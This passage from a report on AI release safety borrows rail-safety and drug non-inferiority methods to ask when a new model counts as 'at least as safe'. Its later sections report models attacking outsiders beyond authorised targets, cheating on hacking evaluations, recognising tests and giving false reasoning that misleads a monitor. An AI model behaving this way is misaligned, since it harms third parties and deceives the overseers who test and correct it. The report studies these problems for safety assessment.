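For each function, the designer has to allow for both breakdowns and "functional insufficiencies", where the system works as designed but handles a situation badly. A language model that recommends the wrong dose usually hasn't broken down, so most of its errors would be functional insufficiencies. A human baseline for Larch 2 could work the same way. The doctors' error rate would set the target, and the developer would still have to show that Larch 2 meets it for each function.

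Larch 1 is the closest match in what it does and how people use it. It is weakest on the requirement that a reference should still qualify for approval. No authority approves frontier models, so the nearest equivalent is whether the developer would release the old model today. GPT-5.6 Sol might fail that test, because it went beyond its authorised target in 48% of OpenAI's trials and the company has since tightened its standards. A rail company in that position would have to find another reference.

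The predecessor also provides no evidence about abilities it lacked. Sol could not attack a well-defended network from start to finish, so its record doesn't show what happens when a model has that ability. Rail law would require the company to justify each such difference separately, and for a new flagship model the differences are likely to include the most dangerous abilities.

Rowan is the best match for environment because it faces the same attackers as Larch 2 at the same time. But a company has to know a reference system well enough to list every way it differs from the company's own, and Rowan's developer keeps its design and misuse record private. Anyone can inspect and test a rival with open weights, but nobody monitors all the copies, so it has no complete service record.

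### The missing scope of use

All of these comparisons would be easier if Larch 2 did one job. In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), EPSF, the French rail safety authority, wants every system containing machine learning to have a defined scope of use, such as a maximum speed and limits on darkness, snow and fog. The company must then guarantee that nobody uses the system outside that scope. A general-purpose model has no such limits. Its customers decide what to use it for, and some find uses its developer never considered.

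A developer can give a general-purpose model a defined scope by selling it as a narrower product. Suppose a hospital uses Larch 2 only to summarise patients' notes, and a nurse checks each summary. If the hospital previously used Larch 1 in the same way for two years with a good record, comparing the two models comes close to meeting all four conditions. The public release of Larch 2 doesn't, because "similar functions" has no clear meaning when nobody can list the functions.

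### How railways treat machine learning

Railways have tried to apply their own conditions to machine learning, but so far they have mostly failed to find a reference. One use they are considering is a camera system that reads trackside signals in place of a driver. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that they aren't a suitable reference because their interfaces are different. A driverless metro communicates with special equipment along the track, while a main-line train on existing tracks has to interpret signals that engineers designed for human eyes.

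EPSF gives the example of a camera that detects obstacles. If the model reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train makes an emergency stop. If it reports smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted maximum, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a tree for an animal doesn't change the train's response, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train accelerate towards them. A model could have higher average accuracy than its predecessor and still mistake people for smoke more often.

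EPSF therefore wants the company to demonstrate accuracy for each output that matters to safety. It also wants the system to stop learning before it enters service and a recorder to store the inputs so that investigators can replay an accident. If the railway later introduces signals that look different from those in the training data, the demonstrated accuracy no longer holds. EPSF presents these ideas as initial thinking and says it has no expertise in machine learning.

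EPSF applies the national principle of non-regression, sometimes called GAME. When a company demonstrates safety explicitly, EPSF checks non-regression for each hazardous situation. The situation's frequency must stay below a threshold that depends on how severe the resulting accident could be. For disruptive innovations, EPSF points to explicit risk estimation.

#### A robot that inspects trains

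Deutsche Bahn's long-distance company wants to automate part of the visual inspection of its high-speed trains. A robot drives underneath the train and takes pictures, and a machine-learning model would flag anything that doesn't look like a normal component, such as a torn cable. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes how the company applies the EU regulation to this project.

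They knew of no valid reference system. One scanner looks for loose bolts and broken springs, and a Swiss train uses AI to look for rail defects, but both assist human inspectors. Neither had proved reliable enough to replace manual inspection. The distinction between assisting people and replacing them also matters for frontier models. A model may have an excellent record with programmers who review every line it writes, but that record is much weaker evidence about an agent that works alone for a day. Even a reviewer offers limited protection because, as EPSF points out, a person can't critically assess a warning that the system failed to give.

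No existing rulebook covered the model either, so Walter and Hegemann used explicit risk estimation. They developed requirements for the training data, labels, tests and monitoring, among other things. But they also kept a comparison with humans. In what they call a shadow experiment, the robot and a human worker inspect the same trains for a set period, and the company compares how often each misses a defect.

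Suppose the trains have 100 defects, and the worker finds 90 and the robot 92. The robot finds 8 that the worker missed, but misses 6 that the worker found. If the 6 are cracks in the wheel assembly and the 8 are loose covers, the trains are less safe with the robot, even though it finds more defects. Walter and Hegemann suggest that the company might let a robot's extra finds offset its misses only when both involve functions with the same safety integrity level, a grade for how reliably a function must work. They leave the question to future research.

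Another difficulty is that nobody knows how well the human inspectors perform. Research on human error in railways gives theoretical values that depend on the type of action and the worker's load, and later work concentrates on drivers and dispatchers. So there was no human baseline, even in a regulated industry with qualified staff and a fixed list of parts to check.

#### Software that drives the train

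In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) studied software that would drive main-line trains and respond to incidents with no driver. For each function, they asked what would happen if its output came too early, too late, wrongly or not at all. They looked for reference systems but did not use comparison with one to manage any of the hazards. Driverless metros were the closest match, but they operate in too different a railway environment. Existing standards covered some hazards, though many of those standards assume that a driver is present. The team used explicit estimation for most of the remaining hazards.

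The team still drew ideas for safety requirements from metros. They also counted protections that the software can't affect toward safety. For example, an independent system stops a train from speeding whatever the driving software does, so the software does not have to prevent speeding on its own.

These three cases count against using comparison for frontier AI, because reading signals, spotting cracks and controlling speed are far narrower functions than answering any question a user may ask. However, part of the problem is that the technology is new. In 2022 Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, found performance far below what safety objectives required in a rail and a car example. Models have improved greatly since then. Once an inspection robot has served well for a few years, it can serve as a reference for its successors.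 Frontier models are unlikely to gain a reference this way, because a model would be obsolete by the time it had completed two years of service.

### Can better medical answers make up for help with weapons?

"Globally" at least equivalent suggests that a model can be worse in one respect if it is better in another. Suppose Larch 2 gives better medical answers than Larch 1, which prevents 200 deaths a year among the 20 million people who ask it about their health. It also gives more help to people who want to build biological weapons. That adds a chance of one in 100,000 each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, so the expected loss is

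10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 deaths a year.

On a plain sum of expected deaths, Larch 2 is better by 100 a year.

The calculation is only as reliable as its least reliable figure. A developer could check the 200 against patients' outcomes, but it can't check the probability of a pandemic that has never happened. If the true probability is three in 100,000, the expected loss is 300 deaths and the verdict reverses. Experts' estimates of that probability could easily differ by more than enough to reverse it.

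STRMTG bans offsetting collective accidents with individual ones, which would rule out this trade even if the figures were exact, because a pandemic would be a collective accident. The guide for automated road transport has no such ban, so a developer might prefer to cite it, but it still requires a justification for each trade-off. The easiest trade-offs to justify concern a single hazard. For example, a shuttle with a weaker sensor can drive more slowly to make the same collision less likely, whereas better advice about blood pressure does not prevent a biological attack.

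The French rules on travellers who switch would also reduce the gain. Under those rules, a metro company gets no credit for passengers who used to drive. Suppose 150 of the 200 people saved would otherwise have relied on a web search or had no advice, and 50 would have used Larch 1. By analogy, Larch 2's developer could count only the 50 who would have used Larch 1, which would turn its claimed advantage of 100 lives into a deficit of 50.

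#### The case for counting benefits

That calculation ignores 150 people who would be alive because of Larch 2. Meta's February 2025 framework, by contrast, considered a model's benefits alongside its risks. Germany's "positive balance of risks" for automated cars also counts the harm a new technology prevents.

This argument is stronger for AI than for metros. A city can count the lives a metro would save on the roads when it decides whether to build one, which is separate from deciding how safe the metro must be. An AI developer makes both decisions at once, and usually no public body weighs the benefits first. If the safety assessment leaves out the benefits, perhaps nobody will count them.

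But a benefit can justify a risk only if the two can't be separated. If Larch 2's developer can block help with weapons and keep the medical answers, the 200 lives don't justify allowing the weapons help. French law separates hazards in this way by banning automated lorries from carrying dangerous goods, so nobody has to work out how many avoided collisions would make up for a tanker explosion.

Sometimes the benefit and the risk are hard to separate. Blocking questions about viruses would also affect doctors and vaccine researchers. STRMTG mentions a similar conflict in vehicles, where a braking limit that keeps passengers from falling could prevent the vehicle from stopping in time to avoid a collision. Engineers can't fully satisfy both requirements, so they look for an acceptable compromise. An AI developer in this position has a fair case for weighing benefits, but only those that a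 better safeguard would eliminate.

Publishing a model's weights makes it much harder to separate its benefits from its risks, because users can remove the safeguards. A developer of open models therefore has a good reason to weigh the two together. But the developer chose this form of release, so the benefits that count are those that publishing the weights adds over selling access to the same model.

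#### Who gains and who bears the risk

The sum of expected deaths also doesn't show that risk shifts from some people to others. Larch 2's 20 million medical users are 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people, so if the pandemic would kill people at the same rate everywhere, those users bear 0.25% of the risk and everyone else bears the rest.

| Group | Deaths prevented per year | Expected deaths added per year |
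|---|---|---|
| Medical users of Larch 2 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 99.75 |

Users would be wise to accept this bargain. Everyone else gets only the risk, and nobody has asked whether they accept it. The developer earns the revenue and decides whether to release the model. A medicine can also cause deaths and still win approval, but the patient who risks the side effects may also be cured.

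STRMTG describes passengers, operating staff and third parties as three groups whose safety GAME protects. A shuttle company would struggle to defend a design that made its passengers safer by making the street more dangerous for pedestrians, although STRMTG doesn't explicitly rule out such a trade-off.

Defenders of the release can reply that the table is too harsh, because people who never use Larch 2 may benefit from the medicines it helps to discover, and society already lets drivers impose some risk on pedestrians. Both points are fair, but the first needs evidence about the particular model, and most people endangered by cars also benefit from road transport. Even if the wider benefits of Larch 2 are large, the decision to accept the risk in return for them belongs to a public authority rather than the company that profits from the model.

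### Hazard by hazard

A frontier developer could follow rail practice and choose a method for each hazard separately.

STRMTG has designers of automated vehicles search for hazards by working backwards from each possible accident to its causes, and forwards from each function to what happens if it goes wrong. Working forwards would never end for a model with no fixed list of functions. Working backwards is more practical, and resembles the method in safety frameworks of starting from a catastrophe and identifying which capabilities would make it possible. However, working backwards is worse at finding harms that nobody has imagined.

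The table shows how Larch 2's main hazards might fare under the rail approach.

| Hazard | Possible reference | Method that rail law would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to routine questions of a fixed kind | Larch 1 in the same use | comparison, plus an analysis of any differences |
| Exceeding instructions while a programmer supervises | Larch 1 with the same permissions | comparison |
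| Exceeding instructions during a long task alone | none, if Larch 1 only ever worked under supervision | explicit estimation |
| Theft of the model's weights | none needed where security standards apply | standards, with explicit estimation for the gaps |
| Help with network break-ins | Larch 1 is less capable, so it doesn't cover the difference | explicit estimation |
| Help with biological weapons | none with a record that shows acceptable safety | explicit estimation |
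| Loss of control | none | explicit estimation |

Comparison works best when errors are frequent and visible and the use is stable, meaning that Larch 2 does the same job as Larch 1 for the same people. Even a short record is informative in that case. Biological attacks are at the other end of the table, and a few months without one would not show that Larch 1 was acceptably safe.

Theft of the weights falls between these cases because it resembles theft of other valuable data. STRMTG lets a designer of automated vehicles borrow a standard from another field, but requires an explicit analysis if no single standard covers the whole danger. For example, bus rules are enough to prevent a door from crushing a passenger, but fire in a vehicle without staff needs several measures together. Ordinary computer-security standards would probably protect against careless employees and common criminals,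 but they may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

#### Letting a simpler system check the model

A developer can also make safety depend less on the model. In *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, Henon (2025), of the International Union of Railways, doubts that engineers can apply the usual safety demonstration to machine learning at all, because nobody knows what rules a trained network follows. Henon proposes having a conventional program check the model's results and make the final decision.

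In the trial, a model marked the track that appeared clear in a camera image. A separate controller used a second camera to check that rails were visible along the marked path, and that they ran parallel at the standard gauge of 1,435 mm with plausible curves and slopes. If the check failed, the train would treat the track as blocked. The model was only about 90% accurate after training on 650 images from a train simulator game, but the safety argument did not depend on its accuracy. The trial was a proof of concept, and the safety argument relied on the assumption that only clear track would pass the controller's check.

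Henon notes that the method suits problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Some of a frontier model's work fits this description, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Advice about viruses doesn't, because a program can't easily check whether the recipient wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

#### What explicit estimation would demand

The European Union lets a rail company make its explicit estimate in numbers, in words or both, but the estimate must reflect every mode in which the system operates. For Larch 2, those modes would include working with outside tools and in teams of agents. A developer that tested only single conversations would not meet the requirement.

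Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the legal criteria against which a rail company checks its estimate, because the EU Code and California's law leave companies to set their own thresholds. Rail's numerical design targets could not replace those criteria, because they limit how often a technical function may fail, whereas a model that explains how to culture a pathogen may be doing exactly what its user wants.

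Rail's methods for estimating risk also mostly exclude deliberate harm. STRMTG's guides exclude suspicious packages and vandalism, and deal with cyberattacks on automated vehicles in a separate analysis. Foreste and colleagues exclude sabotage. The rate at which a component wears out hardly depends on what engineers have written about it, but an attacker looks for weaknesses they missed. A developer that followed the rail approach would therefore have to estimate the risk from biological weapons and cyberattacks explicitly, using methods from security and public health, and ask a legislature how much of it is acceptable.

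## How much evidence it takes to show "at least as good"

A developer with a valid reference, such as Larch 1 for routine questions, still has to show that the new model is at least as good, which is harder than failing to find a difference.

Suppose an old model fails 10 of 1,000 tests and a new one fails 15. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, because chance alone could easily produce it, but this does not show that the two models are equally safe. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to +1.5 percentage points, so the new model may be slightly better, or it may fail two and a half times as often.

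A release rule of "no significant difference" also rewards developers for testing less, because a smaller test is less likely to detect that a model is worse. If the true failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a comparison with 1,000 tests per model would miss the change about half the time, and one with 100 tests per model would almost always miss it.

### Non-inferiority tests

Drug researchers deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. They assume that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, then look for enough evidence to reject that assumption. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new treatment may be and still count as equivalent. The treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. Small trials usually fail because their confidence intervals are wide.

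*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, covers the use of such trials to show that a drug works. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that researchers typically choose them when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The draft also describes "non-inferior safety", where the aim is to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount, which is much the same as what an AI developer has to show.

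If both models really fail at the same rate *p*, the number of tests for each model is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ Δ²,

where Δ is the margin. The value *z*₁ = 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin. The value *z*₂ = 0.842 gives a model that really is as good an 80% chance of passing. With a failure rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points,

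*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 30,600 tests per model.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. (When the true rates differ, the divisor becomes the square of the distance between the true difference and the margin.)

| Change to the example | Tests per model |
|---|---|
| None | 30,600 |
| 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, as in European drug trials | 38,900 |
| Margin of 0.1 points | 122,500 |
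| New model really fails 0.8% of the time | 6,900 |
| New model really fails 1.1% of the time | 128,500 |

A developer needs fairly little evidence to show that a new model is "at least as good" when the model is clearly safer, and a lot when it is slightly worse but still within the margin.

#### Choosing the margin

The formula doesn't determine how large the margin should be. A developer that can run only 4,900 tests could choose a margin of 0.5 points, but then a failure rate of almost 1.5% would count as equivalent to 1%. The European Medicines Agency warns against choosing a margin because it is achievable. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters to patients, the agency wants researchers to admit that they can't demonstrate equivalence. It also rejects the argument that a drug deserves a wider margin because the company expects it to be better in some other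 way. Under that rule, a developer couldn't use better medical answers to justify a wider margin for dangerous errors.

For AI, the margin should also depend on the number of tasks. At ten million tasks a day, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows up to 20,000 extra failures. That might be tolerable for clumsy wording, but Larch 1 makes only 4 serious errors in 10,000 tasks. The same margin would allow a new model to make up to 24, and a model that made that many could hardly count as equivalent.

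#### Tests that can't tell models apart

Sloppy measurement in a drug trial makes the treatments look alike. That hurts a company trying to show that its drug is better, but helps one trying to show that its drug is no worse. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants evidence that a trial could have detected a difference if there was one. The most direct evidence comes from a third group of patients who receive a placebo.

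An AI developer could do something similar by adding a deliberately flawed model to the comparison. If the test can't distinguish that model from Larch 1, a tie between Larch 1 and Larch 2 is little evidence that Larch 2 is at least as good.

### Harms too rare to count

The rule of three is a useful shortcut for rare events. If *n* independent trials produce no events, then with 95% confidence the true rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

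STRMTG's target for a driverless shuttle on urban public transport routes, which is stricter than the human average, is 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per km. To show by driving alone that a shuttle meets it, the operator would need

3 ÷ (5.68 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 528 million km

without a fatal accident. One fatal accident would raise the distance to about 835 million km. Even a shuttle that is twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of covering 528 million km without one, so an operator with a good product should expect to need the longer distance, or more.

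The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match the human rate | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
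| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. It would need nearly 10,000 years to show an improvement of only 5% in the death rate. They concluded that developers could not establish safety through test drives before release.

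Fleets have since become much larger. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo has driven 271 million driverless miles, or about 437 million km. That nearly matches the first RAND figure for deaths but is still short of 528 million km. Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers, and presumably with many versions of its software, so the 2016 argument about what a company can prove before release still holds.

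Comparing rates of common events, such as crashes, takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that in the independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203, which is plenty for a comparison. At the human death rate in the RAND study, we would expect about half a death over the same distance.

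#### What the developer knew beforehand

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that the RAND calculation considers only a car's mileage. Developers already have reasons to think a car is safe before they put it on the road, so the better question is how much the driving adds to those reasons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shuttle's fatal accident rate is either a tenth of the French target or ten times the target. The shuttle then drives 50 million km without a fatal accident, which is less than a tenth of the distance needed under the rule of three. If engineers had good grounds beforehand to put the chance of the higher rate at 10%, that chance falls to about 0.7%. If they had started at 50%, it is still almost 6%.

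This is a more realistic way to reason, and it explains why engineers can approve trains that have never run for a billion hours. However, it relies mostly on the confidence people had before the test. With frontier models, that confidence is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody can yet inspect a large language model and calculate how it will behave, as engineers can with a brake.

Experience alone is an impractical way to show that a release is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The industry would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 for each release.

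### Why 30,600 prompts may not be enough

AI developers have one great advantage over car makers: they can run 30,600 prompts in an afternoon. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, though, and many AI tests are not. Suppose the developer writes 306 prompts and runs each 100 times. If the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests is

30,600 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 606.

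Running the same prompts again shows how consistent the model is on them, and says little about the prompts nobody wrote.

#### Test prompts are not a sample of real use

Waymo's crash rates come from the streets where its cars carry passengers. Test prompts usually come from researchers' ideas about what might go wrong, so their mix can differ greatly from what users ask. Suppose half the prompts in a test concern programming and half concern medicine. The old model fails 1% of each. The new one fails 0.4% of the programming prompts and 1.4% of the medical ones, so it looks better, with an average of 0.9%. But if 80% of users' questions are medical and the rest are about programming, the new model will fail 1.2% of the time in use, more than the old model's 1%.

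A developer that knows what people ask can correct for this, but it can't do the same for misuse because it doesn't know what future attackers will try. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

#### Scores depend on how hard the testers try

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, through better prompts, more computing time or useful tools. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use those tools and work through long tasks. Both can change a score without changing the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

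A tight budget limit can therefore make two generations of models look alike. Suppose the old and new models each complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks on a small budget, but with ten times the budget, the old model completes 25% and the new one 60%. The small-budget test would support a claim that the new model is no more dangerous, but the claim would be wrong about an attacker with money, who will choose the larger budget.

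A high score may also partly reflect cheating, where a model takes shortcuts that the testers did not intend. UK AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Refusals also reduce how much evidence a test provides. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage work on AI safety. It confirmed no sabotage, but some of the models often refused the tasks, and a refusal is little evidence of how a model behaves when it does the work. If a model refuses 200 of 300 tasks and does the other 100 honestly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its sabotage rate for accepted tasks, rather than the 1% it would give if the model had done all 300 honestly.

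### When the newer model knows it is in a test

Drug trials often don't tell patients which treatment they are getting, so that expectations don't affect the result. AI testers can't easily hide the test from the model. In an isolated test environment run by UK AISI, an AI agent worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and part of the research timeline.

Test recognition matters most when it changes from one generation to the next, because it is then a confounder, something that varies with the models and also affects the result. The clearest example so far is UK AISI's October 2026 investigation, which followed Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project.

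For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and notes on earlier failed attempts. The researchers observed whether the model attacked anyone outside the challenge, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. They ran the models without the filters that normally block such activity.

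| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

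The attack rate fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

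Suppose a model attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 95% of tests, its measured attack rate is only 3%.

However, recognition could explain the whole drop only if it were almost total. To score 0.3%, a model as aggressive as Mythos 5 would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests and hold back every time. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, but some real improvement seems more likely. The size of that improvement is unknown, and a developer would need to estimate it to show equivalence within a fixed margin.

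A different kind of suspicion can have the opposite effect. A model that thinks the other people and computers are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can get hurt. Astra's 32% could be too high for this reason, while the newer Claude models' rates could be too low. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

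Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for testing its behavior. In a replay of the original incident, six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs even after the researchers added to its notes an explicit instruction not to attack. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

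### Partial remedies

#### Paired tests

A developer can run fewer tests by giving both models the same prompts. If both models fail on 0.8% of prompts, and each fails on another 0.2% that the other handles correctly, their results differ on only 0.4% of prompts. The developer then needs about 6,200 prompts instead of 30,600, because shared failures don't affect the difference between their failure rates.

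Pairing reduces chance variation but not bias. If the prompts are unlike real use, or only the newer model recognises the test, the developer still gets a wrong answer, though with less testing. Choosing prompts because the old model failed them, as developers like to do, also biases the comparison. The old model would probably pass some of them on a second attempt, so a new model that is no better will appear to have improved.

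Testers can also stop early when the answer is clear. UK AISI has published a tool that uses more computing power where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. A developer has to set the stopping rule in advance, because if it keeps checking the results and stops the first time they seem favourable, it will pass bad models more than 5% of the time.

#### Staged release

A limited release provides evidence from real use, which tests don't. Kalra and Paddock suggested in 2016 that pilot studies might be an essential step before automated cars were widely used, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability.

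The best version resembles a drug trial. The developer sends a random 1% of ordinary tasks to Larch 2 and an equal number to Larch 1, so both models get a similar mix of users and questions. With ten million tasks a day, each model gets 100,000. If Larch 2's true rate is 2 serious errors per 10,000 tasks and Larch 1's is 4, about 92,700 tasks per model are enough to show that Larch 2 isn't worse at all. The trial could finish in a day if somebody can recognise every serious error.

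Rare harms are harder to rule out. Suppose Larch 2 handles 700,000 tasks in a week without causing a particular kind of disaster. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about 4 in a million, which at full scale would mean 43 disasters a day. The first users may also be unusually safe. If the developer begins with vetted companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their strongest hacking models, it learns very little about what criminals would do with the model. And a developer that publishes its model's weights can't return to an earlier stage if the first results are bad.

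#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring provides far more data than any trial, but someone has to find the failures in that data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had reached the open internet during hacking tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else of similar severity. The company was searching transcripts from its own testing and training, and it knew what it was looking for.

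A model's false reasoning can also mislead its monitor. Mythos 5 often insisted, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because this reasoning seemed to justify it. If a newer model produces more convincing false justifications, that alone may make its record after release look cleaner than its predecessor's.

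#### Incident reports

Incident reports reveal failures that no test covered, and other developers can add these to their own tests. The reports are much less useful for comparing rates, because companies notice and disclose different things, and a bare count omits how often a model was used. UK AISI's *Incident Report* is better than most because it includes the number of runs. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the count for Mythos 5 alone at 9 of 43. But 43 runs of one challenge can't establish how the model behaves elsewhere.

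#### Outside assessors

An outside assessor has less reason to choose an easy test or a generous margin. The two comparisons of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of assessor can matter. In OpenAI's own test, the rate of going beyond the authorised target fell from 48% for Sol to zero for Astra. UK AISI also tested Astra before its release and reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol.

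The tests differ, and both have problems with models that suspect they are being tested, so neither result overrides the other. But a developer that ran only one could have reported a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on which it chose. Assessors can reduce this risk by using tests the developer has never seen and by agreeing with the developer beforehand which results would count as worse. Timing also matters. UK AISI published its result more than three weeks after the launch, too late for the public to consider it beforehand.

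### Which baseline is easiest to test against

For everyday errors, the predecessor is by far the easiest baseline. The developer can run any test on both models and can also split real traffic between them at random. The new model probably shares many of the predecessor's failures, which makes paired tests especially efficient.

Human baselines cost far more. If a professional spent ten minutes on each of 30,600 tasks, the work would take 5,100 hours, not counting time to check the answers. A developer can usually buy access to a competitor's public model, but can't switch off its safeguards or see how it performs in use.

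A fixed limit requires the fewest tests, because the developer tests only one model. To show that a model with a true failure rate of 1% is below a limit of 1.2%, the developer needs about 15,300 tests, a quarter of the total for the two-model comparison. But those tests have to measure the true rate correctly, whereas a comparison can tolerate errors that affect both models equally.

The predecessor loses much of its advantage as a baseline for judging how a model behaves unobserved, because a new model can recognize tests far more often than the previous one did. For catastrophic misuse and loss of control, comparison with the predecessor offers almost no statistical help, because the developer has no events to count for either model. The evidence on these risks has to come from what the model can do and how well the safeguards withstand attack.

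## Whether small permitted increases in risk add up

A non-inferiority margin lets a new model be slightly worse than the one it replaces. If each new model then becomes the reference for the next, risk can grow substantially over several releases even though every release passes its test. This gradual shift in the accepted level of risk is called ratcheting.

### How the risk could grow

Suppose a developer lets each release be up to 5% riskier than the last, and every release uses the whole allowance. After ten releases the risk is

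1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63%. Small changes in the margin matter a great deal over a long series.

| Allowed worsening per release | Increase after 5 releases | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 28% | 63% | 165% |
| 10% | 61% | 159% | 573% |

If the margin is set in percentage points, the increases add up instead of compounding. With a margin of 0.2 points per release, a failure rate of 1% can rise to 3% after ten releases.

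The drift is faster when the reference changes more often. A French metro normally needs two years of good service before it can be a reference, so ten steps would take at least 20 years. An AI developer that released a model every three months would take two and a half years.

The 5% margin compounds only because the reference moves. If the developer compared all ten releases with the original model, none could be more than 5% riskier than that model. A moving reference can raise the accepted risk even when nobody has a margin. Suppose every developer promises that its models will be no more dangerous than the most dangerous model on the market, which helps 15 in 100 novices break into a network. If a careless company then releases a model that helps 25, the others may go up to 25 without breaking their promise. The Frontier Model Forum warns that irresponsible developers could shift the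 baseline for everyone in this way.

The Forum also describes a slower process it calls "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to count as a new danger but together add a lot. Suppose 2 in 100 novices succeed without AI, and developers ignore any increase of less than 3 percentage points over what existing tools allow. If ten models in turn each add 2.5 points, 27 in 100 novices succeed, and no developer has had to respond. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen expect post-AI baselines to have the same effect. Both are warnings about what could happen, and neither source gives a measured case.

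Total harm can also grow while every release is safer than the last. Larch 2 has half its predecessor's error rate but ten times the use, so it causes five times as many serious errors. Strictly, this isn't ratcheting, because the accepted risk per use has fallen. To keep total harm level while use doubles every year, a developer would have to halve the risk per use every year, to 1/32 of its starting level after five years. If risk per use rises too, the increases multiply, so a series of models that becomes 63% riskier per use while use grows tenfold causes about 16 times the harm.

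The 63% is a maximum, however. If half the releases are 5% worse than the last and half are 5% better, the risk after ten releases is about 1% lower than at the start. The actual change in risk can't be calculated in advance because it depends on what developers choose to release. Medicine offers some evidence, because regulators have for decades let companies compare new drugs and devices with existing ones.

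### Biocreep in drug trials

Suppose a trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another shows that drug C is not much worse than B. Neither trial includes a placebo, so a long enough chain of such trials could end with a drug that doesn't work. Medical statisticians call this "biocreep".

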